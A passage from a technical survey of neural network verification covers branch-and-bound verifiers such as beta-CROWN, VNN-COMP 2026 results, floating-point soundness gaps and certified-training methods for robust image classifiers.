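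To get tight ranges with little computation, the same paper computes intervals first and uses linear programming only for units that the intervals leave undecided. On an MNIST network trained for verifiability, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the solver averaged 3.5 seconds and 1.9 search-tree nodes per image, with a median of zero nodes. Computing the ranges over all valid images instead of the perturbation set raised these averages to 58 seconds and 650 nodes.

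Katz and colleagues had found that general-purpose solvers performed poorly. Gurobi, a commercial solver, answered three of their eight test queries in about a second each but reached the four-hour time limit on the other five. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. With tight ranges, however, the mixed-integer approach was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a network. It handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, many of which the ranges showed to be always active or always inactive. It also gave the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The solver found counterexamples for 4.38% of test images and proved the rest robust, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

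### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each until all are proven or one fails. Specialised verifiers use the same search with bounds that are faster to compute. They keep a list of open branches, starting with the whole perturbation set, and compute a lower bound on the margin in each. If the bound is positive, they discard the branch as proven. Otherwise they pick an undecided unit and replace the branch with two, one for each state of that unit.

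The search ends when no branches are left, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds a real counterexample. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that the search is still useful if time runs out first, because the lowest bound over all the branches is valid for the whole set.

This search completes the proof for the two-input example, where $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$ and linear bounds gave only $m \geq -0.5$. The verifier first splits on $x_1 + x_2$.

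If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2$ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, which proves this branch without deciding the state of $h_2$.

If $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The unit $h_2$ is still undecided, and its upper line gives

$$m \geq 2.5 - (x_1 + x_2) - \left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2,$$

which is −0.5 at $(1, 1)$. This branch needs a second split, on $x_1 - x_2$:

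- If $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0$, then $m = 2.5 - 2x_1 \geq 0.5$.
- If $x_1 - x_2 < 0$, then $m = 2.5 - x_1 - x_2 \geq 0.5$.

All three final branches, or leaves, have a margin of at least 0.5, so the network is robust. The bound equals the true minimum, and the proof covered the four possible cases with three leaves.

The choice of which unit to split greatly affects the size of the tree. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the unit with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching, or FSB, computes actual bounds for BaBSR's best few candidates before choosing. Wang and colleagues tested both on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network. FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 with BaBSR to 208,000, and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

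A verifier can benefit more from fast bounds than from tight ones. An older verifier that used BaBSR with linear programming averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds on the same properties, and timed out on 36% of them at the one-hour limit. Wang and colleagues' method, with the same branching rule, explored about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time and timed out on 6%. Part of this gain came from graphics processors, which suit bound propagation much better than linear programming.

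### Split constraints in fast bounds

Ordinary bound propagation loses some of the information a split provides. CROWN can fix the chosen unit as active or inactive, but it still minimises over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that belong to the other branch.

This problem occurs in the variant of the example with margin $0.5 + h_1 + h_2$. Before any split, CROWN with lower slopes of 0 gives the exact bound, 0.5. On the branch $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, the first unit is active, so the bound becomes $0.5 + x_1 + x_2$. Its minimum over the whole square is −1.5, at $(-1, -1)$, which is outside the branch.

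β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduce, subtracts a multiple of the constraint. For any $\beta \geq 0$, the term $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is non-negative throughout the branch, so subtracting it can only lower the value there:

$$m \;\geq\; 0.5 + (x_1 + x_2) - \beta(x_1 + x_2).$$

The verifier can now minimise over the whole square. With $\beta = 0$ it gets CROWN's −1.5, with $\beta = 0.5$ it gets −0.5, and with $\beta = 1$ it gets 0.5. For a split that requires a sum to be negative, the verifier adds $\beta$ times the sum instead.

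In a deep network, β-CROWN inserts these terms during the backward substitution, so each pass takes about as much computation as in CROWN. It then adjusts the multipliers and the lower slopes by gradient ascent. Every non-negative multiplier gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps. If the ranges for the hidden units are held fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

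The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible branches. If no input satisfies all the splits in the relaxed problem, the bound can grow without limit as the multipliers increase, and the verifier can discard the branch. CROWN alone cannot detect such branches, so a complete verifier based on it still needs a slow linear-programming check.

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on seven networks with published results from a semidefinite verifier, and β-CROWN's certified accuracy was higher on all seven. On the MNIST network it reached 70.5% at about 21 seconds per image, while the semidefinite verifier reached 43.4% at more than 20 hours per image. An attack put the upper bound on robust accuracy at 76.5%. A single semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter than a single CROWN bound, as in the two-input example, but here thousands of splits gave β-CROWN the better results.

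### Cutting planes

A cutting plane can make splits unnecessary, as $h_1 + h_2 \leq 2$ does in the two-input example. A valid cut also holds in every branch, so one cut may shorten many parts of the search.

GCP-CROWN adds general cuts to bound propagation through additional multipliers, and can take those cuts from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS gets its cuts from branches the verifier has already proven during the search. For example, if the verifier has proven the branch where one unit is active and another is inactive, no counterexample has that combination, so the verifier can exclude it from the rest of the search with a linear constraint on the two units' 0–1 variables.

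Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, compared these methods on the same benchmarks. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN certified 42.0% of the images, GCP-CROWN 47.5% and BICCOS 48.0%, with an upper bound of 53.0%. The average time per certified image was 4 seconds for β-CROWN and about 10 for the two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. These averages exclude images that a method failed to certify, so a method that certifies harder images may look slower. On the oval22 benchmark, both cutting-plane methods raised the share of proven properties from about 67% to 83%, but for the MNIST network GCP-CROWN improved on β-CROWN by only half a percentage point.

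### Splitting inputs instead of units

A verifier can also cut the perturbation set into smaller boxes. Each cut narrows the ranges of many hidden units at once and tightens their relaxations. In the two-input example, cutting at $x_1 = 0$ gives a bound of about 1.17 on the left half and −0.17 on the right half. Cutting the right half again at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof.

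This proof also has three leaves, but its overall bound is 0.1 instead of the exact 0.5. The choice of cut matters here too. If the verifier cuts the right half along $x_2 = 0$, both pieces get a bound of exactly 0, which is not enough to complete the proof.

Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five, so halving each input's range gives 32 boxes. Zhou and colleagues tested input splitting on these networks with α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on these methods. It proved 138 properties in a total of 281 seconds, although on far newer hardware than Reluplex used. Input splitting also suits specifications that cover large regions, where most units may be undecided, and it works for any activation function that the verifier can bound.

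Splitting the input soon produces too many boxes for images, since halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once gives $2^{3072}$. But the perturbation set is usually small, so many units are already decided, and splitting on the rest directly reduces the relaxation error. Unit splitting also makes a ReLU network exactly linear in each case after finitely many splits. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are still curved after a split, so the verifier may have to split the same unit repeatedly.

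Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLU units on larger ones. Another verifier, CORA, splits inputs and ReLU units at the same time.

### Clip-and-Verify

β-CROWN can in principle recompute the ranges of all hidden units in every branch, but this is too expensive for large networks. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations compute these ranges once, at the start. The ranges then stay loose even after many splits have ruled out most of the inputs.

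Clip-and-Verify tightens them with linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. In the two-input example, the first linear bound was $m \geq 0.5 - x_1$. This bound doesn't prove robustness on the whole square, but it does for every point with $x_1 < 0.5$. The verifier can drop those points and recompute the bound on the remaining box. The new bound is 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

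"Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains all the points still in question. A simple formula gives the new box for each constraint. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds over that box, which took 0.3 seconds per branch on one network, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. However, the new box can still include points that the constraint rules out. For example, the points with $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ form a triangle that touches all four sides of the square, so relaxed clipping removes nothing after that split.

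"Complete clipping" applies the constraints directly to the range of each selected unit. With one constraint, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting a list of candidate values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

The table lists the number of branches and the total time for three benchmarks that use input splitting. The relaxed-clipping runs clip after each split instead of before it.

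| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of branches on the controller benchmark by 96% but the running time by only 27%, and it made the verifier slower on the last benchmark. Across all three benchmarks, the verifier proved only one more property with clipping than without it.

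Clipping helped more on harder problems. For a stability property of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while complete clipping proved the property in about 22 hours. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark that uses unit splitting, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proven properties from 121 to 131, where at most 168 could be true.

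## How large a network can be verified, and how far the answer can be trusted

The best evidence on how large a network verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run every tool on the same problems, on machines that cost the same to rent. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores nothing if it doesn't reach an answer. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

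Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, with two each from Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University. Most teams chose a cloud machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier.

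| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, settled about 94% of the problems. SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, with no splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting helps mainly with proofs. The real difference is probably smaller, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that simple bounds could prove.

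The 94% is weak evidence of how often verification would succeed on a new problem. The tool teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Teams also choose their tools' settings and can adapt them to particular benchmarks. The results therefore show what experts can achieve with tools they have tuned themselves.

### A verifier written with AI coding tools

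Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and an AI system wrote the code. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with Opus 4.8, and took two months. Vibecheck combines known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and adjustable ReLU slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

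According to VNN-COMP, Bak is one of the competition's two general chairs. Such overlaps are common in this small field. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also worked on competing tools.

Vibecheck received no penalties, which is good evidence that it has no common, serious bug. But many of the benchmarks date from earlier years, so its developers could test it on similar problems beforehand. A rare bug could also go undetected across a few thousand problems, especially where no other tool can check the answer.

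### Parameter counts are a poor guide

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks. The largest network with a listed size has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in that network's benchmark. But it ran out of time on 77 of the 200 vision transformer problems, even though those networks have only about 70,000 parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
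|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
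| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel alters at most three colour values and probably leaves most of the network's units in the same state. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. The network was the same for all 18, so the difference in time came from the specifications.

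The transformer problems allow every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1/255, a single brightness step. The designers made the networks easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation. They also removed images whose robustness simple bounds could prove, so the share solved understates what verifiers can do on typical images. But the two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, well below the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

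### What makes a problem hard

Undecided ReLU units matter more than parameters, because each one loosens the relaxation and may require a split. A benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units. One way to do that is to replace an always-active unit, which outputs its sum $z$, by two units:

$$z = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z).$$

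If $c$ lies inside the range of $z$, both new units are undecided. For example, if $z$ ranges from 0 to 2 and $c = 1$, the triangle relaxation allows the right-hand side to reach 1.5 at $z = 1$, where its true value is 1. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because the verifier can split the input region into smaller parts. Five tools solved all 32 problems on the lattice networks, which have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems within 116 seconds each, including the "clear of conflict" property for the four networks on which Reluplex had run out of time.

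On a given network, a larger $\varepsilon$ widens every unit's range, so more units become undecided. Problems tend to be hardest when the smallest margin is close to zero, because then only a tight bound can prove robustness. In the two-input example, raising the constant from 2.5 to 3.1 would lift the first linear bound from −0.5 to 0.1, so no split would be needed. When $\varepsilon$ is far too large for the network to be robust, an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly.

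Depth makes these problems worse, because loose ranges carry over from layer to layer and leave more units undecided. Some operations also make verification harder. Transformers multiply computed values by each other, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The traffic-sign networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, and no tool proved any property of them.

Training a network for verification can offset much of the difficulty that size and depth add. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, but their designers trained them using CROWN's bounds. Verification can still be slow, and on one network trained for verification, α,β-CROWN reached a 1,000-second limit on 14% of test images.

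One benchmark takes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, the kind used in the NP-completeness proof, and encodes them as networks with a single hidden layer. Four tools solved all of them, though the formulas had at most 100 variables.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Take the sum

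$$100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

If a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, it gets 0 when it calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right, but 1 when it does the subtraction first. A network's layers add up many products, and different machines and software libraries may add them in different orders, so two copies of a network can give slightly different scores.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that attackers can exploit this gap. They searched for inputs that a trained network misclassified in floating point even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust there. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

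A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on ordinary processors. They used a machine without a graphics card in 2025 and one with a graphics card in 2026.

*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that careful rounding is still not enough, because it guarantees only that the bounds contain the exact real-number result. In the sum above, the exact result is 1, so a sound verifier could report the interval $[1, 1]$ while the deployed network computes 0. A malicious designer can use such a sum to change the network's behaviour on one kind of machine. The researchers built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

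Someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier can't rely on the proof unless it covers the arithmetic of the deployed system. But in an ordinarily trained network, rounding errors are usually small, so a proof that the margin is at least 0.1 is much safer than a proof that it is barely positive. Users therefore need the bound and an estimate of the rounding error as well as the verdict.

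Rounding also complicates the competition's check of counterexamples. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that broke the specification's limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and counted against any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but the result did not count against other tools.

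This compromise leaves some contradictions unresolved. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, and neither tool was penalized. At least one problem therefore counted as both proven and disproven, presumably because its counterexample was valid only within the tolerance.

### What the error counts miss

Ladner and colleagues count false proofs and missing counterexamples in the same penalty column of the results table. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers and 8 on another benchmark, but the published totals do not show how many were false proofs. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score on both benchmarks to zero. Without them, it would have finished third,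 ahead of PyRAT.

False proofs are the more dangerous error, and they are hard to detect because a false proof looks the same as a correct one if no tool can find a counterexample. SoundnessBench therefore includes problems with counterexamples that its designers hid where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. On the 2026 version, which has 60 problems, SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's own team had proposed this benchmark, and it was the only one on which the tool received a penalty.

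The 3-SAT benchmark also has known answers, and CORA and SuperSimple both received penalties on it. *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs further problems whose answers follow from the mathematics. It reports several numerical tolerance issues and one programming bug in widely used verifiers. It also proposes "Difficulty Profiles", measurable properties meant to describe what makes a problem hard.

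Most benchmarks have no known answers, so a false proof can go undetected. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties in about a second each, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have found a much better method, but its results need independent confirmation. It received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the designers of this one warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT's results also lowered other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned only 61.5 points because ACT set the maximum for the benchmark.

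Some answers credited as proofs are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited 204 of them, and SobolBox received only two penalties. NNV and n2v can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition awards all of these answers the same 10 points as a proof.

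A correct verifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the specification. The competition's first specification format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could make its proofs checkable, as counterexamples already are, by writing down each case and the inequalities that settle it. The branch-and-bound proof for the two-input example would then consist of three lines:

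- If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, then $m - 0.5 \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + x_2)$.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0$, then $m - 0.5 = 2(1 - x_1)$.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 < 0$, then $m - 0.5 = (1 - x_1) + (1 - x_2)$.

Every bracket is non-negative on the square, so $m \geq 0.5$ in each case. A checker has to confirm that the three cases cover the square and that each line follows from the network's weights, including the upper line for $h_2$ in the first case. It can do this with exact fractions. The verifier has already chosen the splits and multipliers, which is the hard part, so the checker can be a much smaller program with fewer places for bugs.

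Researchers, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on proofs of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them is a long-term goal for the competition. Alabsystems' open-source verifier, *ny*, already writes certificates in exact fractions for some of its proofs, according to its developers.

The main obstacle is the size of the proof. A search with millions of branches may need a proof with millions of cases, which take time to store and check. Even a checked proof covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic, unless its inequalities allow for the deployed network's rounding errors.

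## Training networks so that they can be verified

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If $z_j = f_y - f_j$ is the gap between the correct class's score and the score of class $j$, the loss is

$$\ell(z) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-z_j}\Bigr).$$

It is close to zero when every gap is large and positive. Ordinary training computes this loss on unaltered images. To train for robustness, one would ideally reduce the largest loss over the perturbation set $C$, but computing that maximum is as hard as verification, and training would need it for every image on every pass through the data. Researchers therefore use one of two stand-ins:

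$$\ell\bigl(z(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in C} \ell\bigl(z(x')\bigr) \;\leq\; \ell(\underline{z}).$$

The left-hand loss is computed on $x_{\text{adv}}$, the altered image that an attack found. It may underestimate the worst-case loss because the attack may have missed a worse one. The right-hand loss is computed from $\underline{z}$, which contains lower bounds on the gaps, usually from interval bound propagation. It overestimates the worst-case loss whenever those bounds are loose. Adversarial training reduces the left-hand loss, and certified training, in its original form, reduces the right-hand loss.

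The two-input example, where $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, has only one other class, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The true minimum margin of 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 0.47. An attack that reaches $(1, 0)$ finds this loss, while an attack stuck in the flat quarter of the square finds only 0.08. The interval bound of −1.5 on the margin gives a loss of 1.70.

### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

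The standard attack in adversarial training is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes an image in small steps that increase the loss, and moves the image back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the resulting image. De Palma trained networks this way with ten steps per image and tested them with AutoAttack and a complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, one network classified 88.23% of unaltered images correctly and 73.26% under attack, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of images. At 8/255 the figures were 78.16%, 41.62% and 0.0%. The verifier ran on only the first 500 test images because such networks take so long to verify.

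Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) got a similar result in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They ran the verifier on the first ten images for each of five adversarially trained networks, and it did not prove robustness for any of the images within 1,000 seconds.

The two-input example suggests why. Its margin is positive even at the worst point, so adversarial training has little left to correct. The loss doesn't depend on the interval bound of −1.5 or on the number of undecided units. In a deep network, bounds this loose can require far more splits than the verifier can finish, and this failure to finish may account for much of the gap between 73.26% and 1.2%.

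Adversarial training does not always produce such extreme results. De Palma's adversarially trained network for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, had 17.4% certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, while a network for a larger dataset had 0% at the same $\varepsilon$. The TinyImageNet network's training penalized large weights ten times more heavily, which may have kept its bounds tighter.

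### Training on bounds, and why loose ones can work better

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss, so the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. Training on the full interval loss from the start is unstable. Kaulen and colleagues report that Gowal and colleagues solved this by raising $\varepsilon$ from zero over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

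Interval training makes verification much easier but greatly lowers standard accuracy. Among the published results that De Palma collects, the best interval-trained networks have 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 48.94% and 34.97% at 8/255. The example shows one way this loss can arise. Suppose the margin is $2.5 - c\,(h_1 + h_2)$, where $c$ is a weight that training can change. The network is robust whenever $c < 1.25$, but the interval bound, $2.5 - 4c$, is positive only if $c < 0.625$. Interval training pushes $c$ below 0.625, which reduces the network's response to its inputs more than robustness requires.

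Networks trained on tighter bounds often turn out worse than those trained on looser ones, even though tighter bounds should reduce this problem. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden units and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output. In De Palma's collection of results, it reaches 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 32.59% at 8/255, both lower than training with plain intervals.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and colleagues named this paradox and explained it by two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. A loss is continuous if small changes in the weights never make it jump. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can cause such jumps. For example, if the margin is $0.5 + h$ and the unit's sum ranges from −1 to $u$, the lower line has slope 0 and the bound is 0.5 while $u$ is just below 1. If training nudges $u$ just above 1, the slope switches to 1 and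 the bound drops to −0.5, although the network has barely changed. The interval bound is 0.5 in both cases. Gradient descent relies on small steps having predictable effects, so these jumps can disrupt it.

Sensitivity is how much the loss changes when the weights change slightly. CROWN's upper line has slope $u/(u-l)$, and both $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights of all earlier layers, so one early weight can affect the bound through many slopes. Interval bounds depend on the weights more simply. Melis and colleagues also cite evidence that interval training, unlike training without intervals, brings a network's interval bounds closer to its true output range.

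The paradox has exceptions. In De Palma's collection, CROWN-IBP has 22.14% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 19.82% for plain intervals. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to set how much weight CROWN bounds keep at the end of training on CIFAR-10. For the best networks, this weight was higher at 2/255 and almost zero at 8/255. Loose bounds therefore seem to help most when the perturbation set is large.

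### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

Most recent methods combine the two stand-ins. CC-IBP mixes the gaps at the attack point with their interval lower bounds, then computes the loss:

$$\ell\bigl((1-\alpha)\, z(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{z}\bigr), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives adversarial training and $\alpha = 1$ gives interval training. In the example, if the attack finds $(1, 0)$, CC-IBP uses a margin of $0.5 - 2\alpha$.

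MTL-IBP mixes the losses instead of the gaps:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\bigl(z(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline{z}).$$

The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss for the same $\alpha$, because $\ell$ is convex. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the example gives a loss of 1.09 for MTL-IBP and 0.97 for CC-IBP.

SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box of radius $\alpha\varepsilon$, placed inside the perturbation set as close to the attack point as it will fit. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example, the box covers $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from −0.5 to 0.5. The interval bound on the margin over this box is −0.5, the same value that CC-IBP uses.

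None of these losses is guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

The best $\alpha$ depends on the perturbation set. De Palma used 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, since interval bounds in a deep network can be far below the true gaps. Certified accuracy peaks at an intermediate $\alpha$, because the verifier times out on robust images if $\alpha$ is too small, and the network loses accuracy if it is too large, leaving fewer correct predictions to certify.

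At a perturbation radius of 2/255, mixed losses improve greatly on plain interval training. De Palma's CC-IBP networks average 79.83% standard accuracy and 63.51% certified accuracy, about 12 and 7 percentage points higher than interval-trained networks. At 8/255, they gain about 5 points of standard accuracy but no certified accuracy.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same seven-layer architecture as the student, which trains with CC-IBP. The student imitates the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's $i$-th feature on the unaltered image. CC-Dist adds a multiple of this penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

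$$\sum_i \max\bigl\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\bigr\}.$$

Here $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ mix the student's feature at the attack point with that feature's interval bounds, using the same $\alpha$ as in the loss. The penalty keeps the student's features close to the teacher's over the perturbation set, or over part of it when $\alpha$ is small.

The table gives De Palma's main results, averaged over six training runs. ImageNet64 is a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

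| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
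| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |

Distillation improves standard accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points and certified accuracy by about one point or less. The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. Teachers trained only on unaltered images gave worse results, which suggests that the student benefits from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

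Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a term that trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. They argue that this target is gentler than fixed labels, because adversarial training with fixed labels always rewards a larger gap between the logits, while a teacher that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 sets a target gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

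AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, slightly above CC-Dist, but with lower standard accuracy. When Melis and colleagues reran both methods at 2/255 with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%, nearly 5 points below De Palma's own result for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. The rerun lowered CC-Dist's score by several times the amount that distillation had added, so small differences between papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

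### Which gains survive careful tuning

Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods: plain interval bound propagation (IBP), CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark, with an automated search over settings such as the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up and the mixing weight. They then compared the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy that each method achieved, rather than a single best configuration per method.

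At a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most of the reported progress disappeared. Each of the four methods produced some of the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and the differences between them were small. Plain intervals and CROWN-IBP certified the most images among networks with high standard accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy had priority.

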